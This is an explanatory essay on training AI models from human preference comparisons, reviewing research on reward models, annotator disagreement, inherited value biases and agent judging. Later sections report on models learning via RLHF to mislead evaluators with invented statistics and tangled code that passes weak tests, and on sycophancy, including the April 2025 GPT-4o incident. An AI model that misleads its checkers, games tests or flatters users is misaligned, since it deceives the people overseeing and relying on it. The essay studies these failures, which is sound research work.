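One test of the idea used 1,812 choices that 50 people made between short clips of a delivery van on a grid. The regret model typically gave the clip a person chose a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing. The improvement was small, but it helped the software learn to drive well from fewer comparisons. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many projects have trained on real people's choices while assuming that those people chose by adding up rewards.

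The distinction probably matters less for chatbots. Developers usually treat a whole answer as a single action, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method for training language models can be derived from either assumption. The distinction may matter more when a model carries out a long task and an annotator compares a sensible plan that failed with a reckless one that happened to succeed. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are trained and on the interface. If so, the annotation guidelines should also specify which one to judge.

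### Asking for more than a choice

The most direct way to learn how much a difference matters is to ask people, because their choices alone don't show it. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two models on three prompts. The first model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The second improves the style of its answers to the other two, an improvement worth 0.2 units on each. The second model wins more comparisons, so counting wins ranks it higher. Rates of agreement don't show the difference in value either, because nearly everyone would reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only choices can always find the best model.

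Such trade-offs arise in practice because training changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt. During one run of direct preference optimisation, the average loss fell, but the loss ended higher than it started on 27 of the 100 test examples that Whitfill and Slocum tracked. The data did not show whether those examples were the ones that mattered least.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for each of more than 25,000 pairs. Annotators said this took 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less error than a model trained on choices alone. The annotators didn't pay real money, and the test was fairly easy because only one of the models was trained on amounts, but the result does show that the amounts are not just noise.

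Whitfill and Slocum treat the preferences as the developer's own, so they do not claim to settle disagreements between people. They also rescale each annotator's amounts to have the same spread. This stops a rich or excitable annotator from dominating, but it hides whether one person has more at stake overall than another.

Another reply is to keep the choices and let the reward model represent disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional models, which give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. An answer that some people love and others hate gets a wide range. The team tested this on Anthropic's 2022 dialogue data, where some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward models' training data didn't include which instructions each annotator had followed. The table shows how often each model ranked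 a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training, and how often it identified the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Identifies the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
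| Trained on both, judged by the low end of each range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging answers by the low end of the range roughly halved the failures with little loss of helpfulness. This works when a wide range signals danger. It could backfire in the tenants' case, because the paragraph on legal aid is also contested, and caution would hurt the people who need that information. Somebody therefore has to look at what the disagreement is about before deciding how to treat it.

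Researchers can also let annotators say that they cannot judge. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the answers dramatically, which suggests that many people had been guessing. Christiano and colleagues offered this option in 2017. Knox and colleagues also offered it, then dropped the responses that used it. Dropping them keeps guesses out of the data, but the reward model will still have to score the kinds of answers that people found impossible to judge, by extrapolating from easier ones.

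### Would a written reward avoid these problems?

Designers can lack settled preferences too. A designer who sets the penalty for a crash at 50 today might choose 200 next month. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their doubts to the written principles that some developers use to train models, since those also rest on human judgements. But a reward formula scores the same answer the same way every time, and anyone who reads it can see the penalty and object to it. The effect of annotators' wavering is harder to see because it is spread over thousands of separate choices.

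A written reward doesn't resolve disagreement between people either, because it also gives each answer a single score for everyone. A designer scoring the answers about the boiler would have to decide how much legal aid is worth, and one who had never needed it might leave it out entirely. Comparisons would count the votes of the 40% who do need it. But a designer who did include legal aid could give it whatever weight seemed fair, while the reward model's 0.41 depends on who was in the sample and which other answers they saw.

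The only problem specific to comparisons is that they don't record how strongly someone prefers one answer to another. A reward function does record strength. A penalty of 50 for a crash, for example, sets exactly how bad a crash is relative to everything else. Designers often get these numbers wrong, as more than half of the experts did with the hungry agent. An annotator who rates how much better one answer is than another does a small part of the designer's job, but has to judge the size of only one difference at a time.

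## Why might language tasks be easier?

Much of the evidence against comparisons would apply to robots as well as chatbots. People who expect comparisons to work better for language give five reasons. The written formulas for scoring text are poor, so a learned reward can more easily improve on them. Pretraining has already given the model concepts such as politeness and accuracy, so comparisons only need to select among them. The KL penalty keeps the model's output close to ordinary text. An annotator can read a whole answer but can't see everything a robot does. Recognising a good answer is also easier than writing one.

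### Is word overlap easy to beat?

The classic comparison of a learned reward with a written formula is a 2020 OpenAI study by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues. They returned to the Reddit posts that earlier models had summarised by copying. They began with models trained to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. Annotators made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries (Meta's higher count of 176,625 covers the whole public dataset). The team then trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way.

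The team also worked more closely with its annotators than OpenAI had in 2019. It trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned by imitation, the figure was 43%. Training on comparisons also made summaries longer, which annotators tend to like, but after a correction for length they still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time. They gave that model's summaries seven out of seven 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the Reddit users' summaries and 20% for those of an imitation-trained model of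 the same size. The models trained on comparisons also summarised news articles nearly as well as people had, without any training on news summaries.

To compare ROUGE with the reward model, the team sampled several summaries of each post, kept the one with the highest score, and asked annotators to judge it. Choosing from more samples optimizes the score more strongly. As the number of samples grew, summaries picked using ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those picked using the reward model. ROUGE matched annotators' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained on comparisons.

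The reward model was also reliable only up to a point. As the team trained policies with weaker KL penalties, the reward model's scores for the summaries kept rising, but annotators' opinion of them rose at first and then fell, so higher scores eventually went with worse summaries.

The learned reward clearly outperformed ROUGE, but ROUGE was at a disadvantage. It measured how closely a summary resembled one written by a Reddit user, and annotators already preferred the trained models' summaries to those, so a higher ROUGE score couldn't separate a very good summary from a good one.

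In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested BLEU with much better references. They took about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared, had language models write reference answers to the same prompts, and picked the answer in each pair that was closer to the references. The table shows how often each method agreed with the users.

| How the better answer was picked | Agreement with users |
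|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a strong model | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the largest reward model, which would make the gap smaller still.)

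BLEU also worked well as a training reward. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 5,000 prompts where its answers had scored badly on BLEU. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the reward, to 45.9 with the smaller reward model, and to 40.0 when it was trained to imitate the references directly. On a smaller Qwen model the reward model's lead was wider, 36.2 to 33.8, and on a Llama model BLEU was slightly ahead. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. The BLEU-trained model's answers were also more factual on two of three sets of questions.

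So the premise that written metrics are poor is less secure than it was in 2020. But BLEU's accuracy now depends on its reference answers, and someone has to supply one for every training prompt. Just over half of the references in the main training experiments came from models such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, so BLEU's scores partly reflect earlier human comparisons. BLEU also still does badly on mathematics, where two correct answers can look quite different. Each model made only one pass over 5,000 prompts, so the experiments do not show whether BLEU would remain reliable under the kind of optimization that made ROUGE fail.

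### Do comparisons only select a concept?

The reward models for the 2017 Atari agents had to learn what mattered in each game from scratch. A reward model for text starts as a copy of a language model, which already distinguishes a polite reply from a rude one and a summary from a list. If it already has the right concept, training on comparisons only has to pick out that concept.

In an ideal case, a model would need very few comparisons to find the right criterion. If it has a million candidates and each comparison rules out half of those that remain, twenty comparisons are enough, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If annotators followed the right criterion only 75% of the time, each comparison would carry at most 0.19 bits of information instead of one, and the model would need a little over 100. Real training is far less efficient, but Ziegler and colleagues got cheerful text from only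 5,000 comparisons.

Their copying summarisers show what can go wrong. Pretraining might supply the concept "accurate", but it might also supply "taken word for word from the original". If annotators' choices fit both, more comparisons of the same kind will not show which one the annotators were using, although the calculation above assumes that each new comparison rules something out.

The starting model also has leanings that no annotator gave it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that a reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama favoured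 "Freedom", though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

A further test used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "skills") or communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). It included 54 versions of the prompt, half of them asking for the worst thing ever. For the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a preference for certain words.

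The same split appears in the language models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues showed this with the formula behind DPO, which lets one treat any model as the result of training another on some hidden reward. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is

r(x, y) = β log(π_Llama(y | x) / π_Gemma(y | x)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

On its own, this formula gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. On the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" then had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

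Training on more comparisons only slowly reduces what a reward model inherits from its starting model. When Christian and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma reward models on the same 77,000 comparisons with identical settings, the gap between them narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With another dataset, the two models came close together only after roughly 100,000 comparisons, more than Stiennon's team used for its whole project. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. A gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although their method deliberately preserves more of the starting model.

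These tests mostly used one-word answers, so they do not show how much a liking for "freedom" would change advice to a tenant. But they count against the simplest version of the argument. Comparisons select among concepts only where they provide evidence for one over another. Elsewhere, the result depends on the starting model's tendencies, so someone who picks Llama over Gemma because it is cheaper to run is also choosing part of the reward.

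The policy also inherits values from earlier training. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed a small Llama model that was first trained to imitate chat answers and then trained on two popular preference datasets. The preference training barely changed the model's stances on abortion, whichever of three algorithms the researchers used. For values like these, the choice of example answers to imitate mattered more than the later comparisons.

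### Does it help that models know what people value?

A stronger form of the argument is that pretraining has supplied something close to human values, as well as useful concepts. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the problem designers would face without those values. A fire has trapped your mother in a building, and you have a machine that makes any outcome you specify more likely. It doesn't understand English, so you set it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each outcome you rule out leaves other bad ones possible, and Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

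Today you could describe these outcomes to a language model and ask which is best, and it would pick the one in which your mother walks out unhurt. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett takes the behaviour of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, as significant evidence about how hard alignment is. Barnett separates the problem of producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person would from the problem of making an AI pursue the outcomes that the function rates highly. Barnett thinks that writers on AI risk had expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving the first, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and read its assessment, but does not claim that this solves the second.

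Yudkowsky rejects this account of the history. In a note added to the parable in May 2024, he explains that it was about the complexity of what an AI would have to be made to want, not about what an AI can predict or understand. A very capable system would know that people dislike explosions. The hard part, on this view, is getting that knowledge to govern what the system does.

Other critics doubted that the function was good enough. One said that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers what's good" is also a short instruction, but that nobody thinks it solves the problem. A defender replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be built into the system whose plans it judges. Another critic argued that a model may handle everyday dilemmas as well as an ordinary person and still be unable to identify goals that remain good when a powerful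 system pursues them. Such a system could produce outcomes that people would approve of but shouldn't, much as the robot hand only seemed to grasp.

The two sides partly meant different things by "human values." The term can mean what people say when asked, which a language model reproduces well, or what they would endorse after much longer reflection, which nobody can look up.

For reward specification, Barnett seems to me to have the better of the first exchange and the critics the better of the second.

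A reward model is the kind of function Barnett describes. A developer who has a good one has specified the reward. Whether training gives the policy that goal is a separate question, which also arises with a handwritten reward. The objection about powerful systems is harder to answer, because training itself searches for whatever scores highest. Stiennon's reward model scored ordinary summaries accurately, but its scores became unreliable when policies were optimised hard against it.

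*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* continues the argument about caring by responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book warns that training produces a mix of inhuman drives that happen to earn high rewards, and that these drives lead to disaster once the system becomes more powerful or its situation changes. The essay grants that this is a serious concern but finds it less worrying for systems of intermediate ability.

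### How much does the KL penalty protect?

A robot usually starts training with nearly random movements, so its policy has to change a lot to become useful. A language model already writes fluent text when this training starts, and it might have produced most good answers without further training. If the KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting policy, the reward model only has to be accurate on fairly ordinary text.

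How well this works depends on β. Suppose the starting model gives an absurd answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above every other answer. At β = 1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the absurd answer by e², or about 7, and it stays very rare. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies them by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the policy gives the absurd answer 99.8% of the time. A larger β can prevent this, but it also limits how much the policy learns from correct scores.

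There is some evidence that staying close to the starting model matters in practice. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) cites a 2024 study of RLHF and DPO that compared how often a model ranks pairs of answers correctly with how often its own answers win comparisons. The two measures rose together only while the model stayed close.

But ordinary text can still be bad. A copied summary is ordinary, and so was the explicit material that OpenAI's model wrote after the sign error. Training can also exaggerate a habit that looks harmless. Chang and colleagues found that their BLEU-trained Qwen models began 27% to 52% of answers with "Certainly!", depending on model size, though the phrase appeared in under 1% of the references. Models trained with the reward model often began with "Sure!" instead. The researchers suspect that training amplified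 a slight tendency left over from pretraining.

The penalty doesn't remove inherited values either, because it keeps the policy close to a starting model that has them. Christian and colleagues add that weakening the penalty would address only half the problem, because the reward model also has inherited values.

### One reward for every subject

Language also makes one part of the job harder. A reward function for driving has to weigh many things, but they are much the same on every journey. A chatbot's reward has to cover requests as different as condolence letters, tax questions and computer code. Warmth matters more than completeness in a condolence letter, but less in instructions for resetting a boiler. The reward model therefore has to infer from each prompt which qualities matter and by how much, then combine them into one number. Weighing ten qualities for each of fifty kinds of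 request would take 500 weights, and annotators would have to provide enough comparisons to determine them all.

Rewards that do well on one kind of text often do badly on another. BLEU performed closest to the reward models on writing and code, and much worse than them on mathematics. When Chang and colleagues averaged BLEU with a reward model, the combination matched users' preferences more often than either alone, so each probably measured qualities that the other didn't.

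The unevenness is greater when models act as agents, using software tools over many steps. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,171 pairs of trajectories, which are full records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. One trajectory in each pair handled the task better. The table shows how often four of the judges they tested picked the better trajectory, compared with 50% for guessing.

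| Judge | Hard plans over several turns | Recovering from errors | Refusing unsafe requests | Average over all seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, a general language model | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 70.0% |
| Inf-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5, a general language model | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 61.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% | 66.5% |

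Qwen-Plus had the best average of all the judges but was little better than chance on refusals, at 56%. GPT-5 was the best on refusals, at 85%, but worse than chance on hard plans. A developer who trained an agent on any one of these judges would get good guidance on some tasks and close to none on others. The refusal category has only 51 pairs, so small differences there mean little, but the gap between these two judges is large.

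### Answers that are no longer short

Text has the advantage that annotators can see all of what they are judging, at least when the text is the whole product. An annotator comparing two letters to a landlord sees everything the tenant will see. Annotators who watched robot clips could not see the forces at the joints, and the camera angle fooled one of them.

This advantage is weaker for agents, whose trajectories can take a long time to read. A pair totaling 32,000 tokens is about 24,000 words, which would take a person more than an hour and a half. Language models read faster, but Wang and colleagues found that their accuracy as judges was fairly stable only below 4,000 tokens. It dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. General language models, which had to read both trajectories at once, declined more steeply than reward models that scored each one separately.

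Weak judges made mistakes that a hurried person might make. When a user changed the request partway through, they often favoured the agent that had completed the original plan. They favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that simply answered. They gave credit for retrying after an error even when the agent had only repeated the same failed call. They could also miss an unsafe step at the end of a long run of helpful ones. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to take unnecessary actions that look like progress.

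These results have limits. Panels of language models supplied the labels, though two people independently checked 291 of the pairs and agreed with each other well, more so on refusals than on complex plans. The worse trajectories were also designed to be hard to spot, and stronger models have come out since the tests. But agents' tasks have been getting longer too, so judging them may not get easier even as the judges improve.

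### Is recognising easier than writing?

Barnett finds it persuasive that evaluating something is usually easier than generating it, as Leike and colleagues did when they proposed reward modelling. Stiennon's results fit this well. Annotators only had to choose between summaries, and the model trained on their choices wrote summaries they preferred to the human-written ones. But other people had written the Reddit summaries, probably quickly, and more careful writers might have given the imitation-trained models a better start.

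Being able to recognize a good answer also matters less than it used to for everyday requests. Comparisons are attractive when nobody can easily write a good answer to every prompt, but a developer can now get a strong model to write thousands of them cheaply. Using BLEU to score outputs by their overlap with these answers gives a reward that works almost as well as one learned from comparisons. Recognition matters most for tasks where no existing model gives a good answer, but people are also most likely to misjudge answers to those tasks.

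Even a short answer can be hard to judge. The tenant with the broken boiler can tell at once which of two letters is clearer and more polite, but judging which is right requires knowing whether the law each one relies on is still in force. A tenant who already knew that might not have needed help with the letter.

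## When can people not judge a text reliably?

A tenant who can't tell whether a letter gets the law right will judge it on other things, such as how confident it sounds and whether it cites a statute. An annotator in the same position will do much the same, and the reward model will learn to give higher scores for confidence and citations. Training then makes answers look better to annotators. Their actual quality also rises if annotators can easily check them, because correct answers are then the most likely to look correct, but otherwise it may not improve.

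As a made-up example, suppose a question is too hard for the model, so all its answers are wrong. Half are clumsy, and annotators accept 10% of those. The other half are polished, and annotators accept 70% of those, or 40% of all the answers. After training, nearly every answer is polished and annotators accept about 70%, though the answers are still wrong.

Suppose a model sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes a polished wrong one, and annotators accept the wrong ones 70% of the time. If they accept right answers 95% of the time, right answers receive more reward on average, and training makes them more common. If annotators can't tell the two apart, they accept right answers only 70% of the time as well, and training doesn't favour them.

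### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect. They used two models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. Answers to both tasks could be checked reliably. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the answer to each question, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests (34 on average).

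The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There was too little human data on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers wrote a rule that gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed its two easiest tests. They chose two because people checking a program in a pilot study had written 2.4 simple tests on average.

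People then judged the models' work without knowing whether it came from before or after training. For the questions, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes each and could run the code. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Approval | Mistaken verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
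|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from errors that were harder to spot.

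Before training, the model's argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, the model backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The model's programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students evaluating them had to rely on their own tests. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's clearer attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

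The evaluators were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model's training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues used the answer key as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

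The reward in the programming experiment was a handwritten imitation of a hurried reviewer, so the result is only indirect evidence about comparisons. The imitation's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. The experiment also used small models from 2023. Current models would get far more of these problems right, so the same effect could now appear only on harder tasks, where people need more than three minutes to check an answer.

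Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity. This existing method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own model it did little better than guessing.

### Agreeing with the user

An answer can also look right because it repeats what the reader already believes. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tends to do this at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the best-known study of its causes, by Sharma and colleagues. That study found that annotators in Anthropic's dialogue data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training against reward models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. The paper also cites later tests in which models complied with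 up to 100% of illogical medical requests, or took either side of a moral conflict depending on who was describing it. Those tests show that the problem persisted, but not how much of it came from feedback.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) presents a theory in which a form of annotator bias predicts when a learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. It also studies what happens as training optimises that reward more strongly.

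Suppose a tenant wrongly believes that withholding rent is always legal, and 55% of annotators prefer the answer that agrees. The Bradley–Terry reward gap between the two answers is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the starting model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy amplifies this slight preference and gives the agreeable answer 88% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, if 55% of annotators prefer the correction, the model will correct the tenant 88% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how tests of language models fail, rejects the claim that RLHF always makes models more sycophantic, because the direction of the change depends on the bias in the comparisons.

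*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also proposes a remedy. The developer picks the policy closest to what ordinary training would have produced, from those that are no more sycophantic than the starting model. This requires a measure of sycophancy, which somebody has to define. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that a crude measure could penalise politeness, since a model can be courteous or admit uncertainty without endorsing a false claim. Among other things, it suggests asking the model the same question while varying the user's opinion. For example, the model should describe the law on withholding rent the same way whatever the tenant believes, because the law is the same.

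### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

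OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Someone has to choose the weight of each. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the feedback signal probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the feedback signal from that of the other changes.

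Unlike an annotator's comparison, a thumbs-up rates a single answer, and the user gives it immediately and without guidelines. The user is also the person being flattered. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who has just been told that their plan to quit their job is brilliant may click the button at once and regret the advice months later.

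Several checks failed to stop the release:

- The company's automatic tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Such trials rely on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups was likely to do well.
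- Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some of the testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI went with the positive numbers despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The judges in the user trial were the kind of people the model had learned to please, a weakness Ziegler and colleagues had warned about in 2019.

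After restoring the old version, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before its release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had already promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. Neither account measures the effects of these commitments. The changes keep user feedback and mostly add a written criterion that the feedback had failed to enforce, along with people who have the authority to act on it.

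### Ten minutes on a research proposal

Most people would recognise flattery once they knew to look for it, but with some texts even specialists don't know what to look for. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for research on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, wrote the proposals in response to questions such as why defences that score well in tests fail in use.

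Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals on a scale of 1 to 5. For each proposal, four of them gave a score and their confidence in it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often one researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
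|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Discussion helped only when the researcher ended up strongly confident. Across all the judgements, agreement was slightly lower after discussion, but the samples are small, so the drop could be due to chance. Discussion may have brought views closer together within each pair but not between the pairs.

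To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

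Some of the models' trouble came from misreading the task. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question behind it, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on 18 pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs written for different questions.

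These scores measure agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research, so a model that disagreed with the labels could occasionally be right. A developer training a model to write good proposals would face the same uncertainty. Expert comparisons are available, but a reward model trained on all of them would learn from labels that other experts agree with about half the time.

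AI models do much better when experiments can show whether an idea works. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models fixed research problems and measured how well they designed experiments and learned from the results. Over eight tasks, the best model, Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human experts, who used 2.3 times as much computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two tests don't contradict each other, because choosing a research direction and running experiments are different skills. But a poor idea can go unnoticed in *TASTE*, where it gets only a few minutes' reading, whereas in *TasteVal* it produces a poor result.

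### Do time, expertise and AI help fix this?

More time would help with some tasks. The answer key for Wen's questions came from people who had as long as they liked, so careful readers can get them right. But even WebGPT's ten minutes per comparison would cost too much for the largest collections.

Removing the time limit may not be enough, though. One of Wen's reward models had learned from people who judged without a time limit, yet training on it raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 24.1 points, about the same as the 23.5 points for the reward model based on Chatbot Arena. The two reward models learned from different kinds of data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

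A commenter online objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The schedule did allow only roughly six minutes for reading and four for discussion. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement, which gives some idea of what more time could achieve.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
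|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More reading and research might resolve the misreadings, confusing passages and gaps in knowledge, which make up about a third of the total. It probably wouldn't resolve the two most common causes, which account for 44%, because one depends on results that don't exist yet and the other is a difference in values.

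Expertise does not guarantee reliable judgement. The students who judged programs were experienced in Python, yet they still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones after training. Experts may be more useful for telling developers which of their judgements to trust. In *TASTE*, keeping only strongly confident judgements after discussion raised agreement to 68%. Also requiring a two-point gap in scores raised it to 83%, though on fewer than 20 pairs of proposals written for the same question. But this filtering discards most of the labels, including those for the proposals that are hardest to judge.

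AI models can also help by pointing out errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 OpenAI paper, Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. Annotators preferred its critiques of naturally occurring mistakes to human ones 63% of the time. The model sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead an annotator who trusted it. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, but raised fewer false alarms.

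Debate gives the annotator an argument on each side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, tested it on the same collection of passages and questions that Wen's team later used. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers, and the judges couldn't read the passage. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. In Wen's experiment, the evaluator saw only one argument, and nobody had a reason to point out that its statistics were invented.

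Both results are encouraging, but they come from tasks with factual answers. A bug makes a program fail, and a passage either supports an answer or doesn't. Wen and colleagues also point out that researchers had mostly not tested such aids on misleading errors, the kind that training on human approval produces. The safety researchers in *TASTE* effectively held small debates of their own, and their overall agreement was no higher afterward.

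### Which texts remain easy to judge?

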